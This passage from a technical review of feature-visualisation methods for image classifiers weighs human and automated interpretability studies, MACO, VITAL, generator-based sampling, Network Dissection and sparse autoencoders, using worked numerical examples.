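where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and α sets how quickly the probability rises. The score for a unit is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

The paper gives α as 0.16, but that can't be right if α multiplies the difference, as the formula is written. DreamSim uses cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, so the difference can't exceed 4 and p couldn't exceed about 0.65, yet the paper reports scores up to 0.99. Presumably the program divides by 0.16 instead.

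On that reading, suppose that q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, and that q⁻ has averages of 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.30, Δ(q⁻) is −0.10 and the difference between them is 0.40. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2.5, so p is about 0.92.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared the program with the human answers from the nine-network study, after using 5% of the study's units to set α. With natural examples as references, its scores for individual units correlated with people's scores at 0.80. They estimate that noise in the human answers would limit any predictor to about 0.82. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98. With two older similarity measures, the correlations for individual units were only about 0.5 and 0.7.

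They then used the program to make new predictions. From the untested units of GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they took the 42 with the highest machine scores in each network and the 42 with the lowest, and tested 236 new participants on them. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99 and the low-scoring ones about 0.6. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones and in between on random units. The correlation between human and machine scores was 0.85. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the program made its predictions before anyone had seen the units.

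The program is less well tested for feature visualisations, for which the paper reports a correlation of 0.95, but only between averages for whole networks. The program could rank networks correctly even if it often misjudged single filters. Using it to identify which filters have helpful synthetic images would require a unit-by-unit comparison, which the human data would allow.

The score also has the same limits as the human task. A unit scores high when the photographs that activate it most look alike and differ from those that activate it least. The grass unit from the earlier cow example could therefore score high even if everyone took it for a cow detector.

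### What the score found across networks and layers

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used a program to score how easily people could interpret more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that the same study with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The program scored units using only natural examples, so the findings apply to synthetic images only if units that are easier to interpret from natural examples are also easier to interpret from synthetic images. The human data showed this relationship in a few networks, but not in general.

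The averages for whole networks ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Much of the literature on feature visualisation is based on GoogLeNet, so examples from that network may make other networks look easier to interpret than they are.

More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The nine-network study had found no such relationship for natural examples, but nine networks are too few to detect it reliably. The best units scored about equally well in most networks, and the averages differed mainly because of the worst units. Some networks had a distinct group of units that people would hardly be able to interpret, with scores only slightly above 0.5.

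Convolutional layers scored slightly higher than normalisation layers. Scores were high in the earliest layers, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily after that and dropped again in the last tenth. The human study had found a clear relationship with depth in only two of its nine networks, both trained on captioned images.

Wider layers also scored higher, as one would expect if extra channels reduce superposition. The reported correlation for convolutional and linear layers is 0.94, but it comes from just five averages, each covering many layers. Averaging removes most of the variation between layers, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well width predicts a single layer's score. Width also tends to change with depth, and the analysis doesn't separate their effects.

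In one ResNet-50 followed through training, the average score was already above chance at the start, when all the weights were random. The examples suggest that many units responded to colour at that stage. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

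The score before training shows that people can correctly predict the response of a unit that has learned nothing, as long as something visible, such as blue, separates the photographs that activate it most from those that activate it least. In all these experiments, then, a score above 50% doesn't show that a unit represents a concept. A fairer baseline for a trained filter might be the score of the same filter with random weights.

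### Clarity and polysemanticity

The prediction experiments on synthetic images date from 2020 to 2023. No study of similar size appears to have repeated them for ordinary filters since then. However, the *VITAL* paper includes a user study of its own images, and other researchers have run human tests of sparse features. Much of the newer work measures how readable a unit's natural examples are. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, avoiding synthetic images because these often lie outside the training distribution.

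SemanticLens collects the photographs that excite a unit most and crops each to the part that mattered for the response. A large image model, in this case DINOv2, then turns every cropped patch into a vector. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of all pairs of patches:

clarity = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j.

To measure polysemanticity, SemanticLens sorts the patches into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each and compares the two sums, A and B:

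polysemanticity = 1 − cos(A, B).

The next table gives an invented example in which two patches have a similarity of 1 if they show the same thing and 0 otherwise.

| A unit's four patches | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| Four of fur | 1 | 0 |
| Two of fur and two of wheels | 0.33 | 1 |
| Four unrelated things | 0 | 1 |

Polysemanticity alone doesn't distinguish a unit with two clear themes from one with no theme, because the procedure always makes two clusters. Considering clarity as well helps, though real patches are never as cleanly separated as these.

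Dreyer and colleagues checked the measures in three studies with crowd workers, using units from near the end of several ResNets:

| Measure | What participants did | Results kept |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two units | Found the odd one out among three sets of patches, two of which came from the same unit | 59 of 108 |
| Clarity | Chose the clearer of two sets of patches, and rated single sets | 74 of 90 |
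| Polysemanticity | Decided whether a set had one theme, two, three or more, or none | 85 of 108 |

The similarity measure agreed closely with people's ratings. The polysemanticity measure matched people's judgements better than either clarity alone or an alternative based on how much clarity improves after clustering. For this comparison, the researchers counted "no common theme" as halfway between one theme and several, which affects how well any measure seems to agree with people.

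In the odd-one-out task, participants were right 85.6% of the time, against 33% by chance. But this figure excludes everyone who scored below 55%, along with people whose confidence ratings didn't fit their similarity ratings. If the 49 excluded results had averaged 40%, for example, the figure for all participants would be about 65%. Some of those people were probably careless, but others may have been trying and found the patches hard to tell apart. The nine-network study avoided most of this problem by rejecting people for failing obvious check questions or answering too quickly, rather than for poor results on the real trials.

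Clear patches are also easier to get than correct predictions. Participants in these studies never had to predict how a unit would respond to a new photograph, so a unit could have high clarity and still respond to ordinary photographs in ways that its best patches don't suggest. One could test this by showing people the patches from high-clarity units and asking them to choose between photographs at the 99th percentile.

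## Methods that keep the images closer to photographs

In the prediction experiments, people usually learned more about a unit from photographs than from synthetic images. Several research groups have therefore tried to make synthetic images look more like photographs. This should make the images more readable (a person can say what they show), but not necessarily more faithful (what they show is what drives the unit's response). A picture of a whole dog is easy to read, but if the unit responds only to fur, most of the picture is irrelevant.

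### Fixing the strength of every wave

Each wave in the Fourier parameterisation has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (how far it is shifted). An ordinary Fourier search adjusts both. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduces MACO, a method that fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases.

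Their reason was that Fourier visualisations of a vision transformer's output units had far more energy in fine ripples than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. MACO prevents it by giving each wave the average magnitude r that it has in a large set of photographs. The search is then for the phases

φ* = arg max of the average of a(τ(F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ)))),

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, a is the unit's response and the average is over random transformations τ. Two transformations are enough: adding noise, and enlarging a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image. Fel and colleagues choose phase because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

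The constraint can hide a filter's preference. For example, suppose photographs are rows of four pixels with an average brightness of 0.5, a slow wave of strength 0.4 that repeats every four pixels, and a fast wave of strength 0.1 that repeats every two. A filter with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) detects fine stripes.

| Search | Image | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| MACO | 1.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 |
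| MACO, with the slow wave shifted | 0.6, 0.0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both MACO images reach the highest response that the constraint allows. But the constraint has weakened the stripes that the filter detects and added the slow wave, which is four times as strong and has no effect on this filter. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images, for instance to reveal a spurious feature.

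MACO also produces a transparency mask, which averages the pixel gradients over the whole search and fades out areas where they were small. This helps when part of the image is irrelevant, but it can't remove the slow wave here, because every pixel affects the response.

Fel and colleagues compared the methods on 500 ImageNet classes, using a convolutional ResNetV2 and two transformers. They gave the images generated from the ResNetV2 to six other classifiers, which assigned 82–97% of the MACO images to the intended class but only 20–64% of the ordinary Fourier images. This is good evidence that MACO images show something other networks also associate with the class. But in *VITAL*, a ResNet-50 assigned only 29% of its own MACO images to the intended class, and enlarging the canvas from 224 to 1,024 pixels a side reduced this to 2%. The two papers used different networks, canvas sizes and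 optimisers, so MACO probably needs careful tuning for each network.

An experiment on one of the transformers suggests that fixing the magnitudes alone contributes less to realism than one might expect. Fel and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a trained network's activations on two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike.

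| Search | FID | Response of the output unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier, no transformations | 313 | 12.4 |
| MACO, no transformations or mask | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier, with transformations | 259 | 3.2 |
| MACO, with transformations but no mask | 208 | 5.1 |

Without random transformations, MACO images are no more realistic than Fourier images by this measure. With them, MACO images are more realistic than Fourier images and produce a stronger response, but that response is less than half of what it was without the transformations.

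Fel and colleagues also tested 174 people on the task with partly covered photographs, using output units from a VGG16, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. People who saw MACO images were correct significantly more often than people who saw Fourier images. Those who saw Fourier images did not do significantly better than people who saw no images. The transparency mask made no detectable difference. Since the task requires people to work out which part of a photograph matters, MACO seems to make the images somewhat more faithful as well as more readable, at least for output units.

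### Matching the activations of reference photographs

*VITAL*, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, abandons activation maximisation. Its search looks for an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of a set of reference photographs. For one channel, the procedure is:

1. Sort the activations that each reference produces, from lowest to highest, and average the sorted lists.
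2. Sort the activations that the synthetic image produces.
3. Use the lowest value in the averaged list as the target for the lowest synthetic activation, the next lowest value for the next, and so on.
4. Average the squared differences between the activations and their targets.

If z holds the N synthetic activations in a layer and t their targets, the loss to minimise is

L = Σ over layers of (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − tᵢ)²,

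plus small total-variation and L2 penalties.

Suppose that two references produce the sorted activations (0, 0, 2, 8) and (0, 2, 4, 6), which average to (0, 1, 3, 7). If the synthetic image produces (3, 0, 5, 1), its targets are (3, 0, 7, 1) and the loss is 1. An image tiled with copies of the pattern might produce (7, 7, 7, 7), for a loss of 25.25. VITAL therefore discourages the repetition that is common in ordinary visualisations. Because the activations are sorted, the pattern's position in each photograph doesn't matter.

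The drawback is that each channel has its own sorted list, so the loss doesn't capture which channels should be active in the same place. According to the paper, local details can degrade, giving objects an unrealistic structure, and complicated scenes remain difficult.

For an output unit, the references are 50 random training photographs of the class, and the loss doesn't contain the unit's own weights. Replacing those weights with random numbers would therefore give the same image. The image shows what photographs of the class have in common in the earlier layers, which may differ from what the output unit uses.

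VITAL gives hidden units more influence on their images. It cuts the training photographs into patches 64 pixels wide, enlarges them and ranks them by the unit's average activation. It keeps the 50 highest-ranked patches, with no more than one from each photograph. It then multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the unit's response. The estimate comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides the response among the activations that produced it. If the patches show ears against grass, and the ear and grass channels both have activations of 4, relevances of 1 and 0 change these values to 4 and 0, so the synthetic image needs an ear but no grass.

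The researchers also tried relevance weighting on output units. For the "agaric" class, it kept the mushroom's cap but removed the stem. They describe a trade-off between making an image easy for people to interpret and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning, and they did not use the weighting in their main class images.

The main comparison covers output units, and the table shows its results for a ResNet-50. DeepInversion, one of the competing methods, maximises the class score while matching the activation averages and variances that the network stored during training. The comparison used CLIP, a separate model trained on captioned images, to pick the class name that best fitted each image.

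| Images | Assigned to the intended class by the ResNet-50 | FID | Identified by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21% | 422 | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 361 | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 67% |
| Photographs | – | – | 69% |

The FID here uses the ResNet-50's own activations, and VITAL matches activations in the same network, so a good score is partly due to the method itself. The CLIP result is more independent and is strong evidence that the images are readable. DeepInversion depends on making many images together. When it made images one at a time instead of in batches of 64, CLIP identified only 5% of them.

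For hidden units, the paper extends the earlier test of 90 ResNet-50 neurons to VITAL and MACO images. In 56% of comparisons, a random VITAL image excited its neuron more than a photograph drawn at random from the 50 that excite the neuron most. The figure was 31% for Fourier images and 26% for MACO images. This is a good result for VITAL, which doesn't try to maximise the response, and it is the best evidence that VITAL's hidden-unit images contain what excites the unit.

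In the larger of two user studies, 58 people rated how well class images matched a class name and how well images of ten hidden neurons matched patches that excite those neurons. They also described unlabelled class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The hidden-neuron ratings favour VITAL because it builds its images to match such patches. The free descriptions are more convincing because participants had no label to guide them, and their descriptions of VITAL images were closer in meaning to the true class.

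The smaller study gave 42 people the task with covered photographs. For nine hidden neurons of the ResNet-50, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Fourier images. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method. If so, people gave only eight more correct answers with VITAL than with MACO, a difference that could be due to chance. The scores are far above the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues found for GoogLeNet channels with the older images, so the questions were probably easier. The study reports no condition without images, so it is impossible to tell how much any of the methods helped.

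### Starting from a photograph

Feature accentuation starts the search from a single photograph and changes it to raise the unit's response, while a penalty keeps the result close to the original. In its simplest form, the search maximises

a(x) − μ‖x − x₀‖²,

where x₀ is the photograph and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that part of a photograph has the pixels 1.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 1.0, which give the bar filter a response of 0.2. With μ = 2.5, the search darkens the second and fifth pixels to 0.2 and leaves the others alone. The response rises to 0.6.

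Almost everything in the finished picture comes from the photograph, so its realism is no evidence about the filter. The difference between the photograph and the finished picture is informative, and here it shows which two pixels had to be darker to increase the filter's response. Starting from a photograph also makes it easy to choose which facet of a unit to visualise. A photograph of a golf ball will probably lead to a clearer golf ball, even if the unit responds more strongly to footballs.

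The result only describes the unit's behaviour near one photograph, which makes it more like a heatmap than an ordinary visualisation. A general account of the unit requires repeating the procedure on many photographs. The difference also doesn't show the first and last pixels, which matter to the bar filter but were already white.

### Searching through an image generator

A stronger way to guarantee natural-looking images is to let a generator draw them. A generator G is a network that turns a list of numbers c into an image, and it learns to do so from a large collection of photographs. The search adjusts c instead of the pixels:

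c* = arg max a(G(c)).

Whatever input c the search gives the generator, the resulting image will look roughly like the generator's training photographs. If the filter prefers an image that the generator can't produce, the search will return the best substitute that the generator can produce.

Newer versions search for a prompt to give a text-to-image model. Zhou and colleagues describe DiffExplainer, which adjusts the numerical codes that stand for words, and DEXTER, which chooses actual words. They argue that prompts suit output classes, which have names, better than hidden units, whose patterns may be hard to put into words. In their trial on one hidden feature, DEXTER reached a response of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. The result fits their argument, although they were testing a competitor's method on a task it was not designed for.

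### Sampling images according to the response

Zhou and colleagues propose a different goal, which is to find a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the unit's response. Among all distributions whose average response reaches a chosen level, they look for the distribution q closest to p. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The answer is

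q(x) = p(x)·exp(βs(x)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β depends on the chosen level of response. At β = 0, q is simply the distribution of natural images. As β grows, images that excite the unit become more likely.

In the following invented example, a unit responds to fur at 2, to wheels at 3 and to other images at 0.

| β | Other images | Fur | Wheels | Average response |
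|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% | 2.67 |

Activation maximisation would show only a wheel, but a few dozen samples at β = 1 or β = 3 would almost certainly include both fur and wheels.

The same example illustrates the paper's criticism of top-ranked photographs. Fur appears in 90% of the photographs with a response above 1.99, but in none of those with a response above 2.01. Zhou and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small change in the cutoff can make the KL divergence between the two resulting collections infinite, whereas q changes smoothly with β. They also show that a cutoff tends to select images that only just pass it.

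The divergence is infinite whenever one collection contains something that the other excludes, however rare, so an infinite value can reflect a small difference. In their two-dimensional simulation, Zhou and colleagues also used total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A slight increase in the target response changed the cutoff distribution by 0.017 to 0.035 and the smooth one by 0.013 to 0.019. The cutoff distribution was up to about twice as sensitive, but neither changed much.

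Drawing real photographs with probabilities proportional to exp(βs) would also avoid the cutoff, without any synthetic images. Zhou and colleagues object that, in a finite dataset, a large β gives nearly all the weight to a few photographs. With a moderate β and a large dataset, however, this method seems reasonable and much simpler.

EnergyDPS produces new images with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. At every step, EnergyDPS predicts the finished image, calculates how changing the current noisy image would change the unit's response to that prediction, and moves the noisy image in the direction that raises the response. A larger β means a larger move. The diffusion model needs no retraining for a new unit. Sampling exactly from q would require a correction that is generally impossible to calculate, so EnergyDPS approximates it.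 It also stops making these moves once the response passes a preset cap. The images therefore come from a distribution close to q, but how close is unknown for a real network.

### The experiments on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a convolutional version of DINOv3, an image model. Most of the units they tested were sparse features rather than filters. These features come from a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features. For 100 random features, they adjusted each method to reach a similar response and showed raters four images at a time without naming the method. The raters described what the images had in common and scored how clear the shared content was from 1 to 4.

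| Method | Four human raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The human ratings are averages of the individual scores in the appendix. The paper's main table gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which match the averages for the first three raters only. EnergyDPS has the highest average in both cases, but the raters disagreed about how much better it was. One gave it 2.90 against 2.77 for MACO, and another gave it 3.57 against 1.02.

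There is also some doubt about the comparison with MACO. The paper describes its MACO baseline as optimising pixels directly, but the method of Fel and colleagues optimises phases. If the description is accurate, the experiment didn't test their method. The raters also judged only whether the images had a clear common theme, and images can share a theme that isn't what excites the feature.

The most relevant result for single filters comes from a small extra experiment in which Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS on 100 random neurons and 100 random sparse features, then asked GPT-5.4 to score the images. The neurons averaged 2.24 and the features 2.90. With a pass mark of 2.5, 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features passed. Most individual neurons had no clear theme, even with a generator that draws realistic pictures. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to superposition, which is plausible,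 although the scores come from a single AI rater.

For one sparse feature, samples at low levels of response showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, and samples at high levels showed a tennis ball. A method that displays only the maximum response would have missed the courts. But it isn't clear that the feature responds to courts at all, because a generator trained on photographs tends to draw a court around a ball, or where a ball might be.

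### Building a map of responses

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, present Vis-Lens, a method that uses a generator without following the unit's gradient. It records how strongly the unit responds to many photographs and describes each photograph with 1,024 numbers from CLIP. A small network, a variational autoencoder, is trained to convert these descriptions into codes in a new space and back. Training pulls the codes of photographs with positive responses towards one centre and those with negative responses towards another. The permitted spread around a centre is roughly λ/|r|, where r is the response and λ a constant, so the codes of photographs with strong responses lie close to a centre, while those with weak responses can lie almost anywhere.

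To make a preferred image, Vis-Lens moves a photograph's code z towards the positive centre μ:

z′ = αμ + (1 − α)z.

The method translates z′ back into a CLIP description, and an unmodified Stable Diffusion model generates the image from it. The method uses only the recorded responses of the network under study to photographs, so the image can't show a preference that those photographs don't already suggest.

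Most of the measurements concern predicted brain responses, but Zhao and colleagues also present individual units from two artificial networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. For one unit in a middle layer of the ResNet-50, the photographs that activated it most showed insects on green plants, and so did the generated images. For several early-layer units, the top photographs had no obvious theme, but Vis-Lens still produced a uniform set of images. When α is 1, every starting photograph ends up with the same code μ, so the images will look alike whatever the unit does, though Zhao and colleagues present the uniformity as a success. Those images did raise the units' responses, which is better evidence than their uniformity, but it comes from a handful of examples.

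### How much of the picture comes from the filter

The objection to all these methods is that part of the picture comes from the photographs or generator they bring in, and not from the unit. Fel and colleagues argue that one can't separate a generator's contribution from that of the network under study. They left generator-based methods out of their comparison because a generator improves realism scores automatically.

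The problem would remain even with a perfect sampler. Suppose that 10% of natural images show a car, that every car has visible wheels, and that no wheels appear anywhere else. A unit has an activation of 3 when wheels are present and 0 otherwise. At β = 2, about 98% of the images drawn from q contain a car body, though the unit doesn't respond to car bodies. Top-ranked photographs have the same fault. Optimisation was meant to avoid it, so a method that keeps its images natural loses some of the advantage of optimisation over top-ranked photographs.

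*VITAL* mixed photographs of other classes into its reference images. With 20 such photographs, CLIP's success rate fell from 67% to 47% and the FID rose from 59 to 113. The ResNet-50's own classifications did not reveal this change, since it still assigned 99.9% of the images to the intended class. The output unit was the same throughout, so the photographs must have caused the change.

Zhou and colleagues replaced their generator with one trained only on faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow generator can distort explanations. The face-only generator's images of 100 random features still scored higher than those of the MACO baseline, so these measures evidently can't show whether an image represents a feature accurately.

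In reply to this objection, Fel and colleagues say that MACO needs no trained generator, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the claim. MACO takes only the average strength of each spatial frequency from photographs. These averages contain no objects, so they affect only texture and contrast, and a reader is unlikely to mistake their effect for an object such as a dog.

*VITAL* makes the same criticism of generators and uses photographs only for the activations they produce. It reports that its images remain more stable than those of earlier methods when some of the references are wrong, and that references from the test set work nearly as well as training photographs. Both results suggest that the images don't depend on a few particular photographs. However, misleading surroundings would come from what all the references have in common, which these results don't address. Relevance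 weighting addresses this problem, provided that the relevance estimates are accurate.

Zhou and colleagues accept that their images depend on the generator, and that natural images may leave out unnatural patterns that matter to the network. They argue that people need explanations they can understand, and that natural images are a sensible choice for a network trained on natural images. They also show that the unit has a real effect. For one feature, images from the unguided generator produced an average response of about 0.001, and guidance raised it to 16, so the generator alone almost never drew whatever excites this feature. This confirms that the pattern is somewhere in the guided picture, but the most noticeable object may be something else. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that biases in CLIP and the diffusion model may carry over into their own images.

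### Which units the researchers tested

| Method | Hidden units of convolutional networks | Other units |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 90 neurons of a ResNet-50, plus ten and nine in user studies, all tested in *VITAL* | Output units of convolutional networks and transformers; example channels of a transformer |
| VITAL | The same neurons | Output units of three convolutional networks and two transformers |
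| EnergyDPS | 100 neurons, scored by one AI rater | Sparse features of a convolutional DINOv3 |
| Vis-Lens | Example units of a ResNet-50 | An example unit of a transformer; predicted brain responses |

VITAL therefore has the strongest evidence for hidden convolutional filters, though all of that evidence comes from one network and from the researchers who developed the method. The evidence that MACO improves on Fourier images comes mainly from output units; on hidden neurons, MACO did slightly worse in the 90-neuron test and slightly better in the smaller user study. None of the user studies asked people to choose between photographs at the 99th percentile of a unit's responses, the comparison in which the older synthetic images were almost useless.

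## Visualising directions and sparse features instead of filters

The methods in the previous section change the image but mostly still visualise a single filter or output neuron. The choice of unit may matter just as much. When Zhou and colleagues used one generator to visualise both neurons and sparse features, the features had a clear theme far more often than the neurons did. Instead of a filter, one can visualise a direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's channels. If a(x) lists the channels' activations for an image x, and v lists the weights, the search looks for an image that maximises v · a(x). A single filter is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. Researchers have disagreed since 2013 about whether single filters are special.

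### Random directions and rotated layers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched held-out images for those with the highest value of v · a(x), first for single units and then for random directions. They did this with a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and with AlexNet. The top images shared visible properties for both single units and random directions. For one random direction in the digit network, for example, the top images were digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

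The evidence is rows of real images judged by eye, and such rows may look coherent too easily. Similar images tend to produce similar activations, so the images with the largest activations along almost any direction will probably resemble each other. The experiment shows that random directions can look meaningful, but it doesn't measure whether they look as meaningful as units do.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a count. They used Broden, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. The procedure is:

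1. For each unit, find the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the photograph and mark the region M above that threshold.
3. Compare M with the region L that people labelled with a given concept, and compute the intersection over union, IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, with both areas summed over the dataset.
4. Call the unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and count how many different concepts the layer detects.

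They then rotated the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, replacing each channel with a random mixture of all of them. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the paper, also reports a significant drop for AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on another collection of scenes.

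A threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area. But a unit's marked region is small by design, so high scores are often impossible. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and a unit's region covers 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even if the unit never responds to anything else. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the counts but not the relative order of the networks. For units that people could interpret, they also asked raters whether the automatic labels described the top image patches. Raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for labels written by people.

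The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a direction can pick out coherent images without matching any concept in Broden, which has no label for a loop at the lower left of a digit, for example. Network Dissection would count such a direction as a failure, as it would a filter with an equally clear preference that Broden doesn't label. Later rotation experiments by Kapoor and colleagues, which don't depend on a list of concepts, also found that channels carry something that random mixtures of them lose.

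Filters are therefore probably better units than random directions, but not necessarily the best ones available. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites an earlier finding by some of the same researchers that "virtual neurons", linear combinations of real ones, on average captured coherent features better than individual units did.

### Why a ReLU could favour single channels

In a network's calculations, only nonlinear steps such as ReLUs distinguish the channels from any other set of axes. A ReLU treats each channel separately, so its result depends on which axes it acts on. For example, it turns the channel values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has the coordinates (1.41, 0), which a ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

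A layer can cut off a weak or negative signal in a channel but can't do the same directly along an arbitrary direction. If a feature has its own channel, a ReLU with a suitable bias can remove small amounts of interference from other features. This favours aligning features with channels during training, though superposition has the opposite effect when there are more features than channels. *Probing the Probes* cites an argument by Elhage and colleagues that whether neurons are privileged depends on the network's architecture.

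Nonlinear steps also complicate visualising directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that strengthening the activation along a direction in one layer can change the direction of the resulting activation in the next. Suppose that s is the strength along some direction, and the next layer computes ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 1). At s = 1 the output is (1, 0), and at s = 3 it is (3, 2), which points in a different direction. An image that maximises s may therefore affect later layers differently from a photograph in which s is moderate.

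### Choosing a direction with labels

One way to choose a direction is to train a linear classifier to separate the activations of photographs with and without a concept, such as a horse, and use the classifier's weights as the direction. *Probing the Probes* shows how easily this method fails, using 148 concepts and a late layer of a ResNet-50. For each concept, the researchers trained a normal classifier, collected photographs that it wrongly classified as containing the concept, and trained a second classifier on those mistakes. Although the second classifier was trained without any examples of the concept, it was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing.

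The two directions also had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, so much of what the first classifier had learned must have been things that tend to accompany the concept, such as fields or fences with horses. Someone who visualised the "horse" direction and saw grass might dismiss the grass as a fault in the image, when the image could be accurate and the direction badly chosen.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

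A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. At each position in a convolutional layer, the channels' activations form a list a. The autoencoder turns this into a longer list z, called the code, and tries to rebuild the original from it:

z = ReLU(Wa + b), â = Dz + c.

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction which that feature adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

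‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

averaged over positions in many photographs. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero most of the time. As *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains, features have to compete, because activity is only worth its cost if it improves the reconstruction. One also has to fix the lengths of D's columns, or multiply each activation by its column's length, since otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the penalty with tiny activations and huge columns.

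For example, in the two-channel layer from the discussion of superposition, fur gives (1, 0), text gives (0, 1) and a wheel gives (1, 1). An autoencoder could describe a wheel as fur plus text, with a penalty of 2λ. With a third feature in the direction (1, 1), it could describe the wheel using that feature alone, and the penalty would be only 1.41λ because (1, 1) has length 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a separate wheel feature. However, fur and text together also give (1, 1), so the autoencoder wrongly treats them as a wheel, as the network does.

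The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly inaccurate by design. With λ = 0.2, the total is lowest when the wheel feature has an activation of 0.93 instead of 1. With λ above about 2.8, it is lowest when the feature never activates.

To visualise a feature, one attaches the encoder to the network and runs the usual search on zᵢ instead of a channel. Because the encoder applies the same weights at every position, each feature is in effect another filter, one position wide, on top of the layer. Flovik did this after the final pooling step of a ResNet-18, where only one position remains. For one feature, the image developed from noise into circular shapes and then into objects textured like a golf ball.

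### The missing curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Gorton trained them on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions where the activations were large. The autoencoders had between two and eight times as many features as the layers had channels.

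Earlier researchers had described a family of neurons in this network that each detect curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations had no neuron. Gorton measured responses to computer-drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some of the sparse features matched the known neurons, and others detected curves at several of the missing orientations. These measurements are good evidence because they don't depend on how anyone interprets a feature visualisation. The result also means that someone who looked through the images of every channel would have wrongly concluded that the layer had no detector for those orientations.

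Another neuron in the same layer responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with higher penalties. The feature for both curves became weaker and the two single-curve features stronger. A higher penalty should favour a combined feature for patterns that often occur together, as it did for the wheel, so the result suggests that the two curves rarely do. It also shows that the features found depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

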